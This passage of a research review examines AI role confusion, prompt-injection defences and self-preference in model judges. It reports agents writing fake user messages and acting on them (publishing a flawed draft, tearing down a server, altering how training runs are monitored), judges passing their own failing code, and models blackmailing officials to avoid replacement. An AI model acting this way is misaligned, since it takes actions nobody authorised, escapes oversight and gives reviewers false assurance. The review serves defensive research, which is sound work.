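Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked message either agreed or conflicted with higher-ranked ones. The model learned to comply when the messages agreed, and to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent when they conflicted. This training made GPT-3.5 much more robust to attacks, including kinds that were not in the examples, with little loss of general ability.

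*SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), uses pairs of answers. Each input $x$ contains a user's request and some data with a planted instruction. The preferred answer $y^+$ responds to the user, and the rejected answer $y^-$ responds to the planted instruction. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

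where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the user's answer over the attacker's more than it did before. Success rates fell below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in training.

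This kind of training assumes that the network can find the role signal once the examples reward it for doing so. Good results on new attacks are encouraging, but they don't show whether the model is using roles or has learned what suspicious instructions generally look like. To make the model use roles, the training data needs matched cases in which the same sentence is a legitimate request in the user's message and an illegitimate one in a tool result, because a model that only recognised suspicious sentences would get one of the two wrong.

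Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to evaluate such defences. If training has taught the model to use roles, it should represent a command in a web page internally as tool text. If it still represents the command as user text but refuses it, the training has probably taught it to recognise a pattern instead.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All of these defences rely on the model to treat outside text correctly. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that enforces part of the boundary in software. One model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can only return values to that program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each action against a security policy before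 carrying it out.

Suppose a user asks for the ferry time in their sister's email to be added to their calendar. The first model writes three steps: get the email, extract the time, and create the calendar entry. If the email also asks for a card number, only the second model reads that request, and it cannot add a step that sends one. Even if the second model mistook the sister's words for the user's, it could only return the wrong time.

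CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. A system without the defence solved 84%. The guarantee does not depend on how well the model perceives roles outside the plan, because the model that chooses the actions never sees the untrusted text.

The approach makes the agent less flexible. It suits tasks in which the user's request determines the steps, but has more trouble when the agent must read something to find out what to do next, as with the readme file. People also have to write the security policies. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so outside text can still distort what the agent tells its user. Ye and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic product page might make the model more enthusiastic and tilt its recommendation towards a purchase. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the page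 could have this effect without containing any instruction for a defence to detect.

Commercial agents use looser versions of the same idea. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each always-on agent, called a dot, has its own computer in a protected workspace, users set rules for what it may do, and a separate check takes place before it acts. These limits reduce the harm from a successful injection even if they don't prevent it. How much the separate check helps depends on what it reads, because a second model that sees the same persuasive page could make the same mistake as the first.

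### How far the problem has shrunk

Simple injections now usually fail. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, it succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against most of the models they tested, but 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks also rarely succeeded, though instructions hidden in content that agents process worked far more often than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that the company added to the model's system card, its public safety documentation, in August 2026. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Hidden instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

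Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate. The tests used different attacks and settings, so this ratio does not measure how much weaker the boundary around tool text is. But the indirect route is still the less secure of the two, and it matters most for agents.

A rate of 3% or 4% per attempt would be good for many kinds of error, but attackers can try again. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

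$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker facing Sol's average rate would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. But the average includes many weak attacks, and an attacker who finds one that works can put it on pages that thousands of agents will read.

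## When do models lose track of who said what without an attacker?

Models lose track of who said what mostly in long conversations and long autonomous runs, judging by the reports and experiments so far. A well-known case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking it to preview a draft article and list the five worst typos. Claude listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It followed that instruction and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

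### Instructions the agent wrote to itself

In another of Dwyer's sessions, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and saying it would check the remaining routes by hand.

The LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports similar behaviour in long unattended runs. Two people had left Claude Code running in a loop to check on AI models in training. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" that told it to change how it monitored the training runs, and then followed that instruction. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

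Dwyer collected more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). One user's agent told itself, "Tear down the H100 too," meaning a server with an expensive AI chip, and attributed the order to the user. Another agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as permission to save the changes.

Such reports can't show how common the problem is. As Dwyer points out, people may notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

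### A fault in the harness or in the model

The message about the typos responded to what Claude had just found, so a language model almost certainly wrote it. The dispute is over which role the message had when Claude acted on it. Dwyer at first blamed the harness, which might have labelled some of Claude's internal text as a user message. In that case, "that was your message" would accurately describe the input Claude received. Alternatively, Claude may have written the message in its own turn and then treated it as the user's.

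A model normally cannot start a real user message. The harness stops the model and waits for input once the model produces the tag that ends its turn, so any "Human:" it writes is ordinary text inside its own message. The exception is when the harness ends the input with a user tag, which prompts the model to write the user's message. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) does this deliberately to test whether models can write a plausible user reply to an answer. A harness that did this by mistake could produce a false user message with genuine tags.

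Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code give some support to both explanations. In one note, Anthropic reports fixing a fault that made the harness treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Before the fix, such a message could approve an action waiting for the user's permission. This fault wouldn't produce a remark about typos, however.

Another release note from Anthropic gives more reason to suspect the model. Notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to stop Claude acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". If the problem were only a wrong label, Anthropic could correct it without telling the model this. The quoted phrase also fits a case in the comments on the LessWrong post. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes, and a notice arrived that a background agent had finished. The words "Yes, please commit"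 then appeared, though the user had not typed them. The terminal marked them with the same bullet as Claude's messages and marked the user's real reply with a different symbol. The harness had apparently recorded the approval as Claude's, although it may have sent the model something different from what it displayed.

The thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes a May 2026 session with Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. After the agent offered several options, a message choosing option B appeared, with a date and Cursor's own markers for a user's request. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as if they had. Cursor's staff confirmed a fault in the editor, which sometimes told the model to continue after it had finished, and another in the model, which sometimes repeated the markers from its input. They later said that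 the editor's fault had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the false user messages.

The thread *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Max and thinking, started hallucinating* describes an older Claude model in Cursor inventing a user's replies and answering them. Dwyer became less sure that Claude Code's harness was the cause after readers reported similar errors in other products, including ChatGPT. Several readers said the errors appeared as a conversation approached the limit of the context window, the longest input a model can take.

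These reports make it likely that models write false user messages and act on them, and that harness faults add to the problem. They do not establish what caused Dwyer's own cases, because neither release note mentions them. The complete string that Claude received, including its tags, would show which explanation is right.

Harness design can make the confusion more likely even if every label is technically correct. If programs put their notices in user messages, a user tag becomes weaker evidence that a person is speaking. According to ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's developer interface now accepts system messages in the middle of a task, so notices no longer need to go through a user turn. But the practice continues in places such as Claude Code, where text that a "mod" (an add-on) attaches to a request stays in the user's turn instead of going out as a system message, according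 to a November 2026 changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

A capable model might recognise a false user message by its style. *Section 7*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models wrote imitation user messages and then tried to distinguish transcripts containing them from real transcripts. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored at chance. Mythos Preview also wrote realistic imitations, with natural typos and unexplained commands, although this ability improved more slowly across models than detection. But the test asked models to look for imitations. In the experiments by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, models almost never mentioned text inserted into their own turns unless asked.

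One commenter on LessWrong worried that a model could use false messages to give itself permission to cheat. For example, it could write a message in which the user lets it skip a difficult software test, so that skipping the test would no longer conflict with obeying the user. Both of Dwyer's false messages let Claude stop work early. But other false messages gave it more to do, and none of the reports shows that Claude wrote a message to get permission.

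### Ideas that change owners

A model can also assign an idea to the wrong person without inventing a message. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a long session in which a user and a model wrote a document together. The user asked whether "we" were sneaking another section into the methodology. The model answered, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Bensen calls this genitive dissociation, a loss of the link between a model and its own contributions. The evidence is thin because it comes from Bensen's own sessions and nobody else coded them. The model may have said "you" only because it treated the document as the user's.

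Bensen also describes cases where a model gets the speaker right but changes what was said. In one, a user needed to get away from a software framework that day but planned to return to it later. The model agreed enthusiastically, then reversed the plan by listing "later we'll unify" among the things to avoid. Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help.

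Models may also mistake a user's idea for their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents tasks in which the user offered misleading advice. Statements in which an agent presented the advice as its own idea ("I think…") more than doubled. The agents may have lost track of where the idea came from, but people who accept advice also say "I think" while remembering who gave it. Asking the agents afterwards whose idea it was would be a better test.

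### Remembering who supplied a word

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell things one perceived from things one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of this ability to six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families. In some trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second, while in others it received only the first and had to supply the second itself. The model then had to say whether the second word was external (from the user) or internal (its own), and how confident it was.

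In the first experiment, models were asked immediately where the words came from. The steps took place either in a single exchange or across four. Every model correctly identified all of its own words in both versions, but accuracy on the user's words varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.4% in the single exchange and 100% across four, while Gemma 3 12B scored 47.9% across four.

A model that always answered "internal" would also get the perfect scores, so they don't show perfect self-knowledge. The models did lean towards that answer. Gemma's 47.9% is near chance by itself, but averaging it with Gemma's 100% on its own words gives 74%, so Gemma was not simply guessing.

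Many errors began before the model was asked who had supplied a word. Models sometimes wrote a different word when copying the user's, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. These hallucinations were the strongest predictor of a wrong answer in the first experiment. They also make the question ambiguous, because the word the model wrote was its own. When models copied the word correctly, most of them almost always identified its source.

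Gemma 3 12B is the exception. In the single exchange, it miscopied 63.2% of the user's words but attributed every word it copied correctly to the right source. Over four exchanges, it miscopied only 10.4% but identified the right source for just 53.5% of the words it copied correctly, so it lost track of who supplied words it had read properly.

The second experiment added a delay by having the model work through 10 or 20 word pairs before it answered questions about their sources. Without feedback, average accuracy was 76.3% for the user's words and 38.5% for the model's own, the reverse of the first experiment. Miscopied words could not explain this, because models still made many errors on words they had copied correctly. People show a similar bias in such tests, often mistaking words they imagined for words they saw.

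For most of the models, though, the reversal seems to reflect a change in their default answer. Ranjan and colleagues separated such a bias from real discrimination with a standard measure,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

$H$ is the share of its own words that a model calls internal, $F$ is the share of the user's words that it calls internal, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a model calls 20% of both kinds of word internal. It classifies 80% of the user's words and 20% of its own correctly, but its $d'$ is zero because its answers don't depend on the source. Without feedback, most models had a $d'$ near zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, at 2.01 after the shorter list and 1.62 after the longer one. An unbiased model would need to classify 84% of each kind of word correctly to reach 2.

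In a further version, the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right. Llama 3.3 70B's $d'$ rose to 2.28 after the shorter list, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell to −0.95, meaning that it distinguished the two sources but gave the opposite answers, much as GPT-3.5 did when it claimed another model's text as its own. Feedback also made models miscopy more words. This is a concern for agents, which often receive corrections during long tasks.

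After the delay, the word lists were still part of the model's conversation, so the model could in principle look back and see who supplied each word, whereas a person in such a test has to rely on memory. The researchers left the maximum input length at their software's default. If any conversation exceeded it, the model would have lost the messages that held the answer, and its errors would be weak evidence of how it tracks sources. The study also used short lists of single words, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to an agent's files and tool results.

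### Taking on the partner's role

When two agents talk to each other, one may keep its label but start to behave like the other. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in over 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. Each agent had its own goals, tools and private information, and received only the other's messages. For example, the customer might want a cheap hotel room while the seller tried to maximise revenue. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and offered a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

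Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across 66 combinations of models and settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the kind of sale, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate varied widely by kind of sale, from 17% when buying supplies for a business to 58% when buying a car. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

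Size and reasoning did little to prevent echoing. The two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, echoed in only about 10% of conversations, less often than many larger commercial models. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models that did not reason first, and allowing more reasoning made almost no difference.

The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, though GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely slipped, did so around turns 3 and 4. Ordinary measures of success didn't reveal the problem because the agents completed 93% of all conversations, and a customer agent can book a room but still get its user a bad deal.

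Shekkizhar and colleagues identified echoing by having GPT-4o read each completed conversation. Its judgements agreed with people's in 91.1% of a sample of 150. Some cases are hard to classify, since a model playing the customer well may also suggest a compromise that suits the hotel.

Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests reduced echoing in some models but did not solve the problem. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns disrupted the conversation. A structured reply format, in which each agent had to describe its role in a field before writing its message, worked better and cut echoing to about 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested the format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so this figure leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that echoed most. The role field probably helps because it restates the agent's identity just before the agent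 writes its message.

Customer agents echoed more than seller agents, which suggests that echoing is not only imitation. A standard harness labels an agent's own words as assistant messages and its partner's words as user messages. Post-training teaches models to be helpful when writing assistant messages, and a helpful assistant resembles a hotel's agent more than a guest. An agent playing the guest may therefore be slipping back towards the Assistant character. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that training data may contain more examples of models speaking for businesses. Pairing two customer agents would help to separate imitation from these explanations, because a customer agent that began offering help could not be copying a seller.

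### What internal evidence could explain

These cases involve three kinds of error, which can occur separately.

| Error | Example | Internal evidence that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong role | Claude obeys a "Human:" message inside its own turn | role confusion, as measured by probes |
| Wrong author | Gemma attributes its own word to the user | speaker directions that swap at each turn |
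| Right role, partner's goals | A customer agent bargains for the hotel | drift away from the assigned persona |

Role confusion is the best candidate explanation for why a model obeys a user message that it wrote itself, though it doesn't explain why the model writes one. Some open models infer roles largely from style, and some accept typed imitations of tags. A model with these weaknesses might well obey its own "Human:" line. But the incidents involve Claude, and outside researchers cannot examine its activations to check for role confusion. As for why a model writes the message, pretraining teaches it to continue both sides of a dialogue. One speculative explanation is that after many uneventful checks, the model predicts a new user message as the most likely next event.

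A false message might affect attribution because networks store emotions and traits relative to whoever is speaking now. If a network treated the false "Human:" label as a real change of turn, it might move the Assistant's last question to the directions for the other speaker, as it would after a real reply. The experiments on emotions and traits used correctly labelled turns, so they did not test this.

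Authorship errors in the word test would be easier to study because the models are open. Ranjan and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour, but a linear probe could check whether a model's activations still distinguish its own words from the user's when it answers wrongly. If they do, the model is failing to use information it has. Otherwise, it might have lost the information or stored it in a form the probe could not detect.

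An echoing agent could correctly identify the role and author of every message and still bargain for the wrong side, so better role tags might not help. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine activations, but this could be done with the Llama models in their study. If a customer agent echoes because it is reverting to the Assistant, its activations should move towards the Assistant along the Assistant Axis before it first speaks for the hotel. If it is copying its partner, the hotel agent's traits should instead appear in the directions that represent the current speaker during the customer's own turn.

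## Do models judge their own work and their copies differently?

Many models rate their own work more generously than other models' work, though often by less than early studies suggested. The bias can be large when a model reviews work it has just done in the same conversation. In games against copies of themselves, some models cooperate more and others less. The question matters because developers use language models as judges to rank other models, select training data and approve code, and the judge is often the model that did the work.

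### Separating bias from better work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than it deserves. A strong model may usually vote for its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that comparing raw scores can then suggest a bias that isn't there. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" score meant to reflect the answer's real quality.

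A gold score only partly solves the problem, because a model often also finds it hard to judge answers to the questions it gets wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by checking how the judge evaluates other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

Suppose a model compares its answers to 100 questions with a rival's. Its own answer is better on 60 questions and worse on 40. It votes for itself on 51 of the 60 and on 20 of the 40, and those 20 votes look like favouritism. Researchers then replace its 40 worse answers with equally poor answers from other models. If the judge votes for 18 of these, it would have made most of the mistakes anyway. Only the other 2 votes, or 5% of the 40 comparisons, are evidence of self-preference. In general, the measure is the average of

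$$s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where $s_J(x, a, b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$ to question $x$. The judge's own answer is $o_J$, the substitute is $o_K$ and the rival's answer is $o_R$.

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with 16 models and applied this control. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. It almost disappeared on mathematics problems, but Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers to exam questions by 23 percentage points. The control may remove slightly too much, since it also subtracts any preference for answers that merely resemble the judge's own.

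Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. Bias was measured as how many positions higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did on average. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97 but could hardly have scored higher, because the other judges already placed its answers about second.

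This measure includes differences in taste. A model that prefers long, cautious answers will write them and rank them highly, without favouring them because they are its own. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results don't show whether a model or the other seven models judged its answers more accurately.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested model judges on questions that a program can check, where taste matters less. The judges decided whether texts followed instructions such as "no commas" and whether code would pass particular tests. The study measured how often each judge passed work that had actually failed. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and most of the other judges also favoured themselves. On the simpler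 instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a clear bias.

GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in most groups of similarly difficult cases. But a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging the code. That would make it a poor reviewer of its own work even if it had no preference for itself.

### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues provided the first evidence linking self-preference to self-recognition. When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries also increased. Models may favour their own text because they recognise it, although fine-tuning could also have affected both recognition and preference in some other way.

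Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kind of news summaries. Both models chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they chose inferior summaries by other models. The original preference may therefore have come from poor judging, at least before fine-tuning.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a rival explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that model judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict. Models usually find their own text easier to predict, so a judge that prefers predictable text would favour its own even without recognising it.

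The best support for this account comes from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), in which judges from four families of open models compared answers written only by other models, some from the judge's own family. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from same-family judges than from other judges. These answers were also more predictable to same-family judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This result is correlational, so it doesn't show that predictability causes the preference.

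By contrast, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. The self-recognition and perplexity explanations may overlap, because a model could recognise its own text partly by how predictable it is.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference using choices instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. The selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Even so, self-preference was close to zero once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This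 suggests that self-preference depends on the text itself, but it doesn't show whether the cause is recognition or familiarity, since removing the writing weakens both.

Chae and colleagues found that a selection scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Belief about authorship can therefore affect a rating independently of style. That belief is probably not the main cause of the bias in the medical rankings, where revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

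### Steering against self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to use steering to remove Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's bias towards its own summaries. Llama compared its news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families decided which summary was better. The researchers computed one steering direction from the difference between Llama's average activations when it judged fairly and when it wrongly chose its own summary. They trained another by optimisation.

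Steering reversed up to 97% of Llama's unjustified votes for its own summaries, while a prompt warning Llama about the bias corrected none. But the steering direction computed from averages also reversed 87% to 93% of the justified votes for Llama's own summaries, compared with only 20% to 23% of the justified votes for GPT-3.5's. In effect, it mostly made Llama vote for the other summary. The best optimised direction still reversed about half of the justified votes for each model's summaries. Fine-tuning corrected only 49% of the unjustified votes, but it reversed only 11% of the justified votes for Llama's own summaries.

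The experiment also lacked the control that Roytburg and colleagues later introduced, so some of the "unjustified" votes may have been ordinary mistakes on hard comparisons. If so, the direction would partly represent something other than self-preference.

### Self-attribution bias

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. In the baseline, a user message presented the action in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action was in an earlier Assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the action appears in the Assistant's turn than in the baseline.

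The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Its main tasks involved code, email and other computer use.

| Task | Effect of placing the action in the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|
| Rate patches for real software problems | GPT-5 became worse at telling working patches from failing ones |
| Review unsafe code written after a prompt injection | in one setting, approval became five times as likely |
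| Rate leaks of confidential documents by email | Claude Opus 4 sometimes changed its risk rating from 9 or 10 out of 10 to 0 |
| Rate prepared actions in situations such as phishing | risk ratings fell, though the models had not produced the actions |

In the baseline, GPT-5's ratings separated its working and failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, mainly because GPT-5 gave failing patches higher scores. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest within the same turn, but this doesn't hold for every task. Approval of insecure code, for example, rose most in the previous-turn format. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help.

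GPT-5 could judge its own patches well in a new conversation, so inability does not explain the bias. Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch does not explain it either, because in the baseline this usually moved the model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues found a shift of similar relative size.

The Assistant's role tag alone does not explain the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the Assistant's turn, the bias was usually much weaker and often disappeared. It was strongest when the model had written the text in the Assistant's turn itself. Recognition, familiarity or a tendency to stay consistent could each produce this pattern, and the researchers did not examine the models' internals to determine which was responsible.

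This also explains why an ordinary test can miss the problem. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats, its AUC was 0.99, so the formats looked harmless. A developer might then set a score threshold for accepting patches without knowing that the reviewer scores its own failures higher.

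### Behaviour towards copies

Reviewing tests how a model judges a piece of work, while a game can show how it treats another agent. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. With two players, the pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so contributing lowers the giver's own score but raises the pair's total.

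The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B, so it was false that any model was playing itself. When both players had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, all four models gave less when told they were playing themselves, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round on average. When both had selfish instructions, they gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more.

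The pattern depended on the setup. When the instructions were reworded and models were no longer reminded of the opponent's name each round, the gain under selfish instructions shrank to about half a point for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost nothing for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 and Qwen3 now gave about half a point less. In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. Under collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 now gave more when told they were playing themselves, by up to about 2.5 and 1.5 points, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference.

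A model might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level.

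Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating is better when

$$3s > s + 5(1-s),$$

which means when $s$ is above about 71%. Some models reasoned in roughly this way, though they made different assumptions about what a dissimilar player would do. Their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players, so they did not seem to cooperate out of loyalty to a copy. The similarity score also did not need to mean much. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

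Similarity can also help without such a message. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, pairs cooperated more when their internal representations were similar. Some of the games, such as guessing a word from a hint, require players to anticipate each other, so better results may reflect shared associations rather than greater generosity.

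### Using a model to review its own work

A model can usefully review its own work, but the review should happen in a new conversation, with the work in a user message and no statement of who wrote it. This removes most of the self-attribution bias, and GPT-5's baseline results show that such a review can be accurate. Developers should also test the reviewer on work by the same model, because results on other models' work may be too optimistic.

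Starting a new conversation doesn't remove self-preference, which appeared in the medical rankings even though the judges came to the answers fresh and saw no names. This bias matters most when a model compares its work with a rival's or decides whether its work meets a fixed standard. It matters less when a model chooses between its own drafts, because any general preference for its own writing applies to all of them.

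Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families lowered self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. For code, running the tests is a better check than asking any judge whether the code would pass them.

The games provide little evidence about how a model would review a copy's work. Neither Long and Teplica nor Kundu and colleagues asked a model to do this, and cooperating with a copy for a higher payoff is different from overlooking its mistakes.

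## Would a sharper boundary between self and other make models safer?

The answer depends on which boundary developers sharpen. A model that reliably identified the role of each piece of text would probably be safer. Better recognition of its own writing would help in some ways and cause problems in others. The case is weakest for making a model give more weight to its own interests as distinct from other people's.

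### The case for sharpening

One argument for a sharper boundary concerns authority. To obey its user and ignore commands on a web page, a model must know which text came from which source and must act on that knowledge. Research on role confusion supports the first premise, but the second needs separate evidence.

Another argument is that a model can admit a mistake only if it knows the mistake was its own. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) offers some evidence that models have useful self-knowledge. Models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them broadly harmful, and the ratings changed back when further training realigned them. But a model could know how it tends to behave without recognising its own writing. Authorship can also make a model less critical of its work, as self-attribution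 bias shows.

A sharper boundary might also help a model notice tampering. *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that sensitivity to prefills could become a defence against jailbreaks that start the Assistant's reply with harmful text. But noticing may not be enough, because users can often roll a conversation back, as *The Artificial Self* (2026), a study of how AI systems understand their own identity, points out. If a model announces its suspicion, the attacker learns what went wrong and can try again from an earlier point, where the model has no memory of the first attempt. The study therefore recommends that models rely more on fixed policies and reveal less in each exchange.

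### The case against

A model that can identify itself may favour itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, then tested whether they associated good things with that model more than with another. In one version the other model was "Kingo", which does not exist, so the models could not have learned anything good or bad about it. One explanation it tested was that a positive representation of "self" spreads to whatever a model believes it is. If so, a firmer belief about its identity could strengthen a model's bias, whether or not the belief is true.

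A model might also protect itself. In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some scenarios involved a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement, so a wish to survive cannot explain all the behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

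The remaining worry is that a model that better understands its situation will recognise tests. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, report that reasoning models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. They may try harder to pass, or comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences don't seem real. However, models can recognise many tests without any sense of self. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained linear probes that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That information comes from the prompt, so making a model worse at recognising its own writing would not remove it.

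### Three boundaries

These arguments seem to conflict partly because they use "self" for different things.

| Argument | Boundary it concerns |
|---|---|
| The model gives each text the right authority | role |
| The model admits its mistakes | authorship |
| The model notices tampering | authorship |
| The model favours its own work or its copies | authorship and whose interests count |
| The model protects itself | whose interests count |
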